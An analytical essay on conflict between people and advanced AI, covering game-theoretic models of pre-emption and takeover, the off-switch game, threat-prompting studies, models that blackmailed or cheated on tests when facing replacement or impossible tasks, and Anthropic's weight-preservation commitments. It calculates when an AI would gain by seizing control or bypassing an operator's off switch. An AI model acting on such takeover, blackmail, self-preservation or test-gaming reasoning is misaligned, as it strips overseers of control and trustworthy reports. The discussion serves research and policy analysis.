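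Schelling's worry can come true in this game even if neither side is hostile. An operator might be sure that her system would rather cooperate with someone who trusts it, but think there is a 15% chance that it has wrongly concluded she will probably shut it down. If it has, it will fight, so the chance of a fight is 15%, which is high enough in this game that she should pre-empt. A system that could follow her reasoning would be right to expect a shutdown. Both sides would be acting sensibly on their beliefs, and both would end up worse off than if they had trusted each other.

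The operator's threshold depends heavily on how much she could lose in a surprise attack. If she would lose 1,000 instead of 100, she should strike first once the chance of a fight passes 1/99, or about 1%. If containment limits the loss to 30, she can trust the system until the chance reaches 1/2. Containment therefore reduces the pressure to strike first as well as the damage from an attack.

She can also change the AI's payoffs. If accepting a shutdown were worth 3 to the AI instead of 0, perhaps because she reliably restarts systems that comply, the AI would do better to cooperate whatever she did, so mutual attack would no longer be an equilibrium. This works only if the restart preserves whatever the AI's aims require, so it would fail if she used the shutdown to retrain those aims away.

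### When reassurance is not enough

Two changes to the payoffs turn the example into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the AI gets 8 by attacking an operator who trusts it, because it can take over her computers, and she gets 12 by shutting down a cooperative AI, because she has a replacement that suits her better.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Operator trusts | 10, 6 | −100, 8 |
| Operator pre-empts | 12, 0 | −20, 2 |

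The AI and the operator now each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, even though it gives them −20 and 2 when they could have had 10 and 6. Convincing evidence of peaceful intentions could keep the peace in the assurance game, but not here, because an operator who was certain that the AI would cooperate would attack it and get 12.

Changing only the AI's payoff is enough to remove the peaceful outcome. If the AI gets 8 for betraying a trusting operator, but the operator would still get 0 for shutting down a cooperative system, she would like to trust it but cannot safely do so. This game also leads to conflict, but it is not a prisoner's dilemma, because only the AI has a reason to attack regardless of what the other side does.

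### Two models of conflict between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and advanced AI systems will probably face a prisoner's dilemma under current law. Their argument concerns future systems that have roughly human-level abilities, can plan over long periods, and have goals that partly conflict with people's. Such a system might escape human control but would also risk losing a fight. They consider today's systems too weak to compete strategically with people, since an operator can turn them off.

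In their model, each side can either attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, such as shutdown, retraining or total control. They assume that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, that attacking uses up resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that two attacks destroy more than one attack does. They also assume that each side would try to disable the other permanently, for fear of a counterattack.

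Salib and Goldstein argue that ordinary business incentives give humans reason to attack an AI. A company has little reason to keep an AI that shares 40% of its goals if it can have one that shares 80%. The law lets the company delete the old system, and the authorities would help if the system resisted. The company would keep the benefit of replacing it, while any retaliation might fall on everyone. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

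*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) begins with a single AI deciding whether to seize control. The AI earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs. While people control it, they shut it down with probability p at each step. It can remove that risk by taking over, at a one-time penalty of C. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a higher γ means a more patient AI.

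An AI that never takes over can expect a total of 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p)), where p is the risk of shutdown at each step. One that takes over immediately gets γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C, where C is the cost of taking over, because it spends the first step on the takeover and then runs forever. Saklakov calls the difference between the two totals the confrontation incentive. For a patient AI (γ = 0.99) with a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C, so it gains by taking over if C is below 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, C would have to be below about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, the AI would not gain by taking over even if C were zero.

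The model can also show how an operator's fear might provoke the behaviour she fears. The next table applies Saklakov's formula to the patient AI at different shutdown risks.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Most the AI would pay to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |

If a nervous operator shuts an AI down ten times as often, takeover becomes much more attractive to the AI. However, Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead left the AI with nothing, then at a 1% shutdown risk and a cost of 1, it would need about a 52% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. A shutdown mechanism deters an AI best if it works reliably when the AI resists and operators seldom use it when the AI cooperates. Frequent shutdowns on mere suspicion weaken this deterrent because they reduce what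 the AI gains by cooperating.

Saklakov then adds a human who can trust the AI or pre-empt, and describes most of the payoffs in words. The table compares these payoffs with Salib and Goldstein's numbers and lists the human's payoff first.

| Outcome | Salib and Goldstein | Saklakov |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,000, 3,000 | High, high |
| Only the human attacks | 5,000, 0 | Moderate, 0 |
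| Only the AI attacks | 0, 5,000 | Very low, value of a takeover |
| Both attack | 1,000, 1,000 | Low, low |

Saklakov describes this as an assurance game or security dilemma with one peaceful and one violent equilibrium. Under his theorem, however, peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would lose by taking over. He concludes that conflict is inevitable if the AI would gain or break even, and he expects that most AIs without built-in concern for people would gain. For those systems, his conclusion is as pessimistic as Salib and Goldstein's. In the invented example, changing only the AI's payoff from 4 to 8 represents such a system.

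The two papers differ more deeply on whether people gain by attacking an AI that would have cooperated. In Saklakov's model, people lose the AI's services, so they would rather trust it if they safely could. In Salib and Goldstein's, they gain the resources it was using for its own goals. A company with a better AI ready to run is in the situation Salib and Goldstein describe, while a hospital that depends on a diagnostic system with no substitute is closer to Saklakov's.

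Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model the situation as an assurance game instead. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because theorists use it widely and partly because it is the hardest case to solve. Its difficulty is a good reason to test a remedy against it, but is not evidence that people and AI will face it. The game also depends on who is playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states racing to build superintelligent AI face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the others did.

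Saklakov's theorem also assumes that both sides know each other's incentives. Yet he argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives exactly may take an impractical amount of computation. An operator who cannot tell whether her system would gain by attacking has to act on the probability that it would, as in the example with the threshold of 1/9. She may then distrust even a system that would never attack. Saklakov recognises this danger when he says that an AI's good intentions must also be evident.

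### Why Salib and Goldstein propose rights to trade

Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects to be destroyed, so Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems something to lose. One option is a right not to be harmed, for example by deletion or forced changes to their goals. Even with this right, companies could still make the systems work for them all the time.

In one model, people can exploit an AI or leave it alone, and the AI can obey or attack. An exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking. If the AI obeys, people get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The result is peaceful but uncomfortable. If people left the AI alone instead, it could get 5,000 by attacking them, compared with 3,000 for obeying.

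This peace depends on the payoffs. The AI will stay obedient only if its share is above 1,000, and people will find exploitation worthwhile only if theirs is above 3,000. Both conditions can be met if a one-sided attack yields 5,000 to divide, as Salib and Goldstein first assume. If it yields only 3,999, no division meets both, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI could rely on such a right, because every benefit to the AI is a loss to people, who would be tempted to withdraw the right later. If people expected AI systems to grow stronger, they would have another reason to attack while they could still win. Theorists call this preventive war, which is driven by fear of future weakness, whereas pre-emption responds to an attack that seems imminent.

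Their preferred remedy is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. For example, an AI might agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Without an enforceable contract, whichever side received its part first could refuse to deliver what it had promised. Property rights would stop people from confiscating the AI's earnings, and the right to sue would discourage them from threatening to destroy the AI to force it into a deal.

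A single contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts. Small trade contracts are enforceable, and each one leaves both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, every trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking at the start. War would end the trading, so a patient AI has a reason not to attack.

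Patience has the opposite effect in Saklakov's model. The AI earns exactly as much after a takeover as before it, so the more it cares about the future, the stronger its incentive to remove the risk of shutdown. The disagreement is about whether an AI would be worse off without people.

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might still gain from trading with people even if it became better than them at every task. An AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its scarce computer chips for mathematics. This is comparative advantage, which is also why a lawyer who is quick at tax returns may still hire an accountant. The argument fails if the scarce resource is something people also need. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would do better to let people starve and use their electricity.

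Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic also depends on trade lasting. They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If there were a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading would end for some outside reason, the expected total could never exceed 3,000. For the total to exceed 5,000, that chance would have to be below 0.06%. They describe their numbers as schematic, so the calculation shows only that the prospect of many trades does not guarantee peace.

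Even if AI rights work as intended, fear can still cause a war. Salib and Goldstein point out that rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Peace can survive more suspicion when each side expects more trade. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, a player should attack once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 1 in 1,001. At 6,000, the value of 2,000 trades, the threshold is 1/2, and at 30,000 it is about 96%. Rights would therefore reduce fear most if both sides expected to trade for a long time.

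For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights before AI systems become dangerous. A company that pays a system it could easily have exploited gives up money it could have kept, which is better evidence of its intentions than a promise. It also gives up that money before anyone knows whether the system will ever have aims worth bargaining over.

### Objections to treating AI as a rival

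The arguments for pre-emption and for rights both assume that an AI has fairly stable aims. A language model may respond differently when someone rewords a request, and a system whose apparent aims change between conversations has no fixed payoffs. Salib and Goldstein can reply that their concern is future systems. They also cite experiments in which models hid their goals or resisted changes to them. Their argument applies to any system that acts consistently towards a goal, whether or not the system is conscious.

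This reply is reasonable, but the argument then doesn't yet apply to every system that alarms its operator. The models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did serious harm, but that alone doesn't show whether they had lasting aims. If a system has no lasting aims, pre-emption can't provoke it and rights can't give it a reason to behave, so the operator can go back to weighing the chance of harm against what would be lost by stopping it.

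Developers can also retrain an AI to want something else, which no government can do to a rival. Saklakov shows that an AI which considers attacking people bad enough will never attack, however likely a shutdown is. But Salib and Goldstein point out that nobody knows how to reliably give AI systems the intended goals. An AI that already had other goals would also see retraining as an attack, so developers would do best to correct a system's goals before it was capable enough to resist.

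They would then need evidence that the correction had worked. In the invented assurance game, an operator needs only good reason to think that the chance of a fight is below 11%, not proof that an AI is safe. Testing might provide that. If a surprise attack would mean a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 1%. It would be much harder to show through testing that the chance was that low, especially if a system could tell when someone was testing it.

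The most serious objection to giving AI systems legal rights is that a hostile one could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to a weak system that people could still control. Of a system that could defeat people at no risk to itself, they say, "We are dead either way." They expect systems between these extremes to attack if they have no rights, so at worst rights would delay the war.

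They concede that a delay could be disastrous if the AI used it to become too powerful for people to defeat. To prevent this, they would make its rights conditional on duties. It could not invest in weapons, it could improve its own abilities only with human oversight, and it would have to disclose how it used computing power. They would also deny AI systems general rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve themselves.

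The reply depends on the claim that war is nearly certain without rights. If people and AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, even a risky delay may be worth having. But peace was already possible if they are in an assurance game, and rights might add to the AI's power unnecessarily. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma as the hardest test for their remedy, but their answer to this objection also relies on it to make the alternative to rights look hopeless. The case for rights is therefore weaker wherever reassurance, containment or a less damaging form of shutdown could keep the peace.

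### The off-switch game

An AI that wants only what its operator wants might still avoid her control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this possibility with an AI that is trying to serve a person but doesn't know exactly what she wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the AI as able to act immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can then let it proceed or switch it off.

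Suppose an action would be worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI defers to an operator with sound judgment, she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The AI has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because the operator knows something it doesn't.

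A frightened operator may block good actions too. If she blocks a share f of them, deferring is worth 6(1 − f), which is more than the 2 from acting without asking only when f is below 2/3. If she blocks three-quarters of them, deferring is worth 1.5, and an AI trying to help her would do better to act without asking.

The AI tolerates less interference as it becomes more confident. The table keeps the same gains and losses but changes the probability that the action is good.

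| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring to a sound judge | Share of good actions she can block before deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1/99 |

An AI that was 99% confident an action was good would do better to bypass the operator if it expected her to block even 2% of good actions. This would serve her interests if its confidence were justified, but if the AI were overconfident, it would remove her control in exactly the cases where she needed it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people judge imperfectly, an AI can remain under their supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what they want.

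Fear can make this problem worse. An operator who distrusts the system blocks more of its good proposals, which gives the system more reason to bypass her. If it does, she will probably take that as proof that it was hostile all along, even though it was trying to serve her. Jervis's point about telling defensive steps from offensive ones applies here, because from outside she cannot easily distinguish misguided help from an attempt to seize control.

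Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the AI's other tasks, so that no benefit from those tasks could justify evading it. They note that this priority would be hard to teach from examples of people's preferences. An AI with this priority would obey a frightened operator as readily as a sensible one. If her fear were excessive, the result would be disuse, the loss of useful work, which she could correct by switching the system back on.

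## How AI systems respond to being threatened

Game theory predicts how an AI with stable aims would respond to a threat. Language models may have no such aims, but people already threaten them, and researchers can measure the effect. In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin claimed on the All-In podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", according to a transcript by The Singju Post. He mentioned physical violence, and Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* quotes him giving kidnapping as an example. He offered no figures and did not explain what he meant by "better".

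Language models learn from human writing, in which people often behave differently when threatened. A threat could therefore change a model's answers even if the model feels no fear and the threat, such as kidnapping, can't be carried out.

### Threats in prompts

Researchers at Wharton Generative AI Labs tested Brin's claim later that year, along with the popular belief that offering a model a tip helps. They used hard multiple-choice questions from the GPQA and MMLU-Pro benchmarks. On average, neither threats nor tips made a significant difference to accuracy. On individual questions, changing the prompt sometimes raised accuracy considerably and sometimes lowered it, and the effect was hard to predict.

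Threats may seem to work because someone who threatens a chatbot after a bad answer, and then gets a good one, cannot know what a second polite request would have produced.

Some programmers also threaten AI agents that write and repair software. A collection of such prompts, with over 13,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes a warning that an agent that fails will be replaced by a better model. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) tested threats of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic. The agent did nine debugging and review jobs on one program, repeating each job five times with no motivational wording, five times under threat, and five times with an encouraging prompt that WUJI had designed, for a total of 135 runs. Under threat, it found 10% more faults that the task had not mentioned, but the difference was not statistically significant.

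WUJI concludes that fear does not motivate AI agents, but its experiment is too small to support that, because the statistical tests compared only five totals per condition. Based on the paper's averages and spreads, the true effect of threats could range from a loss of about 15% to a gain of about 35%. The agent did find significantly more hidden faults with the encouraging prompt than with no prompt (25% more), but that prompt also included a five-step debugging method, which alone may explain the gain. An earlier study in the same paper is even less reliable, since it counts 51 hidden faults among a total of 33.

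A user's anger or fear could affect a model's answers even without a threat. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing one of six emotions, including fear and anger, before questions from six benchmarks. Across three models, accuracy barely changed in most cases, though it varied more on questions about social situations. On medical questions, "I am extremely angry" had little more effect than "I am angry". They also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which improved results more reliably than using any one emotion throughout. As in the Wharton tests, wording affected answers to particular questions, but no tone was better overall. Both 2026 papers used models released in 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how the strongest models of 2026 respond.

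Brin may have meant something other than accuracy. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for both damage and improvement from threats, across three models and ten professional fields. The improvements it looks for include analytical depth, completeness and professional language. A long, confident and wrong answer could score well on all of these, so a user who judges by impression might believe that threats help.

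Pressure might also affect how honestly a model works. In *Under Pressure* (2026), small language models received a task they could not honestly complete, then a follow-up message in one of eight tones. The paper reports that the tone changed the models' behaviour. However, the calm message asked for the most truthful answer, while the "pressure" message said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, so a model that took the shortcut may simply have been following instructions. Isolating the effect of pressure would have required a threatening message that still demanded an honest answer.

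### Models that expect to be replaced

In contrived tests, some models acted against their operators after being told they would be replaced. People disagree about whether this behavior reflects a disposition, the performance of a familiar story, or the way researchers set up the tests.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) attributes Claude Opus 4's misbehaviour in fictional scenarios to an "aversion to shutdown". This wording implies that the model has a disposition that might lead it to do something similar in real use. A journalist at The Next Web (2026) gives a simpler explanation, which is that the model had learned from stories about cornered AIs and continued the plot when the test resembled those stories. On this view, the behaviour is not evidence that the model has goals.

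A model's response to a threat may also depend on how the test is set up. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival and misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option. Operators seldom put a system in that position, so tests of this kind are a poor guide to how often it would misbehave at work. Models can also recognise tests. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had to use an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for one such scenario because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never misbehaved. Its good conduct there is weak evidence of how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

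The explanations can overlap. A model that reliably acts like a cornered AI whenever its situation resembles the story has a disposition to do so, wherever that disposition came from. If an operator gives such a model access to email, it could do the same harm whether it is playing a role or carrying out a plan, and OpenAI's models did real damage in 2026 during what were meant to be tests. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If the model is continuing a story, changing the stories it learns from might help. If it is pursuing a stable aim, the developer has to find and change that aim. If the scenario itself is responsible, the test needs fixing more than the model does.

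### Writing that expects hostile AI

If models learn from stories about hostile machines, fear of AI could help produce hostile behavior. Frightened people write novels, warnings and news reports in which AI systems deceive their makers. Developers train models on this text, some models behave similarly in tests, and reports of those tests become more training text. When training on such text causes a model to act against its developers' intended goals, researchers call it self-fulfilling misalignment.

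Anthropic believes that this happened to Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail in the company's earlier tests. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It said that the training Claude received afterwards had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. This is the developer's judgement about its own model, and testing it directly would require retraining the model without that text.

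Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran that kind of experiment on much smaller models. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and varied only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about evil non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

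The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not those in another 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
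|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence here that stories about hostile AI make models hostile is weaker than the evidence that good examples make them behave well. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the documents, and did not raise it on other questions. Both figures are close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Filtering out writing about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral and favourable writing as well as fearful writing, so it is unclear which kind was responsible. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents did not describe.

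Developers normally train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. After such training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose initial training included text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the feedback theory predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added such documents only late in the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

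These models were far less capable than current commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a deception. The budget allowed only one training run per model, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Training on text about well-behaved AI also lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by an average of two to four percentage points.

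The results give people little reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI. Many of the documents about well-behaved AI described a system that considered a harmful action and explained why it rejected that action, and a model that never read about dangers would miss these examples too. Anthropic also found that demonstrations of good behaviour were not enough for Claude, and that teaching it why misaligned behaviour is wrong worked best.

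### Emotion-like representations and conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a mechanism that might connect a stressful situation to bad behaviour. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They call the resulting pattern for each word an emotion vector. The vectors responded to meaning as well as emotional vocabulary. For example, their activity changed when two messages differed only in whether the user had taken a safe or dangerous dose of a painkiller.

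The researchers also tested how adding a vector to the model's activity, or subtracting it, changed the model's behavior. In one fictional test, the model faced replacement and had an opportunity for blackmail. The earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to zero.

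The researchers found a similar effect in seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the test cases. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly boosted it. In one example with "desperate" boosted, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and businesslike, so an operator looking for signs of agitation in the text would have found none.

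Because the researchers altered the model's activity directly, the experiments do not show that a typed threat would have the same effect. The closest evidence comes from six versions of the blackmail scenario, each run 50 times. Versions that produced more "desperate" activity before the model replied also tended to produce more blackmail, but there were only six, and they may have differed in other ways that mattered. In a programming task, "desperate" activity also rose as the model's solutions kept failing, although no one had threatened it. Impossible tasks may therefore be a more practical concern for operators than an angry tone.

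Not every unpleasant emotion pushes a model towards misconduct. Weakening "nervous" activity made the model blackmail more often and express fewer moral doubts, so something like nervousness may restrain it. Moderate "angry" activity increased blackmail, but at high levels the model revealed the secret to the whole company, which left it nothing to bargain with. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" activity reduced blackmail. Someone who threatens a model to make it more careful cannot predict which of these patterns, if any, the threat will strengthen.

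None of this shows that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns that influence behaviour roughly as an emotion would influence a person's, and they make no claim about experience. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user and of fictional characters. They seem to track whatever is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person's mood persists. Stanford's Luo Lab proposes in a comment that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models, but considers it debatable whether the models' emotional computations can teach us about emotional computations in brains.

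### Anthropic's commitments to retired models

Anthropic has responded to the replacement tests partly by changing how it retires models. On 4 November 2025, it promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but not to act on them.

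The company gave four reasons. Some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, some users are attached to particular models, researchers can learn from old models, and models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It called the last reason the most speculative. The company said it could not keep every model running because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

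In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who would miss a model, and the company took steps to do both. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic did more for the next model. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also gave the model a blog because it had expressed an interest in sharing its "musings". Staff review the essays but do not edit them.

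Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, notes that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's commitments to preserve model weights but wanted the company to go further. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, acknowledges that other people find the commitments "utterly ludicrous". The critics' best argument is that Anthropic is treating a trained pattern as a grievance. If a model objects to retirement because it was trained on stories in which machines object, then its answers in an interview about its wishes would reflect a character from those stories rather than wishes of its own.

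The interviews are poor evidence of a grievance. Zvi points out that context heavily influences them, and Anthropic concedes that this can bias the answers. Anthropic's own training also changes the answers, and it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 sound more troubled about retirement. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked about that possibility, a version of the model from before its later training replied that it would accept the decision. The finished model said that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

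However, preserving weights could improve safety even if the model has no grievance. If a model tends to misbehave when it expects permanent deletion, a credible promise not to delete it could make misbehaviour less likely, whether the tendency comes from a story or from suffering. Game theory gives a similar reason to make shutdown less of a setback for a system with its own aims. But a model that wants to keep working gains little from being stored, and in *Model deprecations* Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again. The promise can also work only if the model knows about it and believes it when it decides how to act, and Anthropic's announcement includes no measurement of this.

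Preserving weights costs Anthropic little, by its own account, and lets it study a model or correct a mistake later. The blog is harder to justify on safety grounds. Later models may learn from a retired model's essays how an AI regards its own replacement. Claude Opus 3 told its interviewers that it was "at peace" with retirement, and experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of that attitude might do some good. Essays that dwelt on the injustice of being switched off could do harm.

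## How fear shapes the institutions that control AI

Anthropic made its promises to retired models voluntarily and could withdraw them. A law or treaty binds even operators who disagree with it, and can stay in force long after people have forgotten the events behind it. Mistaken fear or mistaken calm therefore does more lasting damage when lawmakers act on it than when a single company does.

### Three routes from fear to rules

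People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argue in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that this shortcut can reinforce itself when people talk to each other.

Suppose newspapers report that an AI model blackmailed an engineer in a test. A reader who knows little about AI hears her neighbours worrying and takes their worry as evidence. When many people form beliefs this way, Kuran and Sunstein call it an informational cascade. A local politician thinks the story is overblown but says he is worried too, because he doesn't want to look careless. When many people speak this way to win approval, the cascade is reputational. Both the reader and the politician keep the story in circulation, so it is easier to recall and the danger seems more likely to the next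 person. The combined process is called an availability cascade.

It is often rational for someone with little information to listen to others. But a hundred worried people may all be relying on one newspaper report, in which case their agreement is no more evidence than the report itself. Kuran and Sunstein expect people with plenty of information of their own to be harder to sway, which should include many operators. They also describe local cascades, in which a belief spreads only within one region or one circle of activists. Alarm or complacency could spread this way among the staff of an AI company.

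Some people try to start cascades on purpose. Environmental groups publicise disasters to win tighter regulation, and companies publicise huge damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein credit some of these campaigns with drawing attention to neglected problems and blame others for costly mistakes, citing the scares over toxic waste at Love Canal, the apple chemical Alar and the crash of TWA Flight 800.

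Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept exceptional measures, and it can begin without a frightened public. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998), and Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* describes the usual sequence. An official, lobbyist or pressure group declares that something people value, such as the state or civilisation, faces destruction. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can act outside normal political procedure. Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that saying "I do" at a wedding changes a situation instead of describing it.

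Securitisation theory leaves open whether a danger is real. A government could securitise either an asteroid heading for Earth or a harmless minority. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde still thought securitisation was usually undesirable because it leaves less room for argument, and they preferred to return issues to ordinary bargaining. Later scholars gave the audience a more active role in the theory. They also argued that pictures and routine practices, such as building border fences, can make people treat something as a threat without any speech.

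Rules can also follow an accident without much fear, when investigators find the cause and a regulator addresses it. When officials suspended Cruise's licence in 2023, they were responding to what the company had done and what it had failed to tell them, and rival robotaxis kept running.

The three routes predict different things, so evidence can separate them.

| | Availability cascade | Securitisation | Learning from an accident |
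|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a rule rises after | News coverage and other people's expressed worry | A claim by an influential person that survival is at stake | Investigators publish a cause |
| Best-informed people | Often less worried than they say in public | May be the ones making the claim | Mostly agree with the rule |
| What the rule covers | Whatever made the story vivid | Anything leaders say the threat requires | The cause that investigators found |
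| If the evidence weakens | Support lasts while people remember the story | Powers last until someone argues for normal politics | Regulators have reason to relax the rule |

Anonymous surveys would be especially useful for detecting a reputational cascade, because people in one publicly say things they don't believe. Researchers could also compare regions with the same risk but different news coverage. For detecting securitisation, the record of how a measure passed matters more than opinion. A bill that spends years in committee is probably ordinary politics, even if the speeches about it are alarming.

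In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a clear securitising claim about AI. They call superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, "inescapably a matter of national security". They argue that a rival's success would threaten a state's survival, and that this could justify sabotage. The text alone does not show whether their audience has accepted the claim. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 look more like learning from accidents, since the company named faults and repaired them before it resumed. The routes can combine, because an official who wants emergency powers can use an accident to justify them.

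### Public fear and support for regulation

Bans on advanced AI had considerable support among Americans soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 1,099 adults, recruited to match the national population, conducted between May and July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, support averaged 4.66 for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, 4.64 for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI, and 4.90 for regulation that slows development.

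The researchers measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. The average answer was 5.07 for harm to future generations but 3.86 for extinction, which indicates slight disagreement. Pauketat and colleagues report that 48% of American adults in 2023 agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction.

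People who saw more risk in AI supported more regulation, even after Bullock and colleagues adjusted for demographics, exposure to AI and trust. When perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average answer), support for slowing AI was 0.49 standard deviations higher and support for bans was 0.59 higher, or roughly 0.8 points and 1 point on the seven-point scales. Demographics and trust together accounted for 20–28% of the variation in policy views, and adding perceived risk raised this to 46%.

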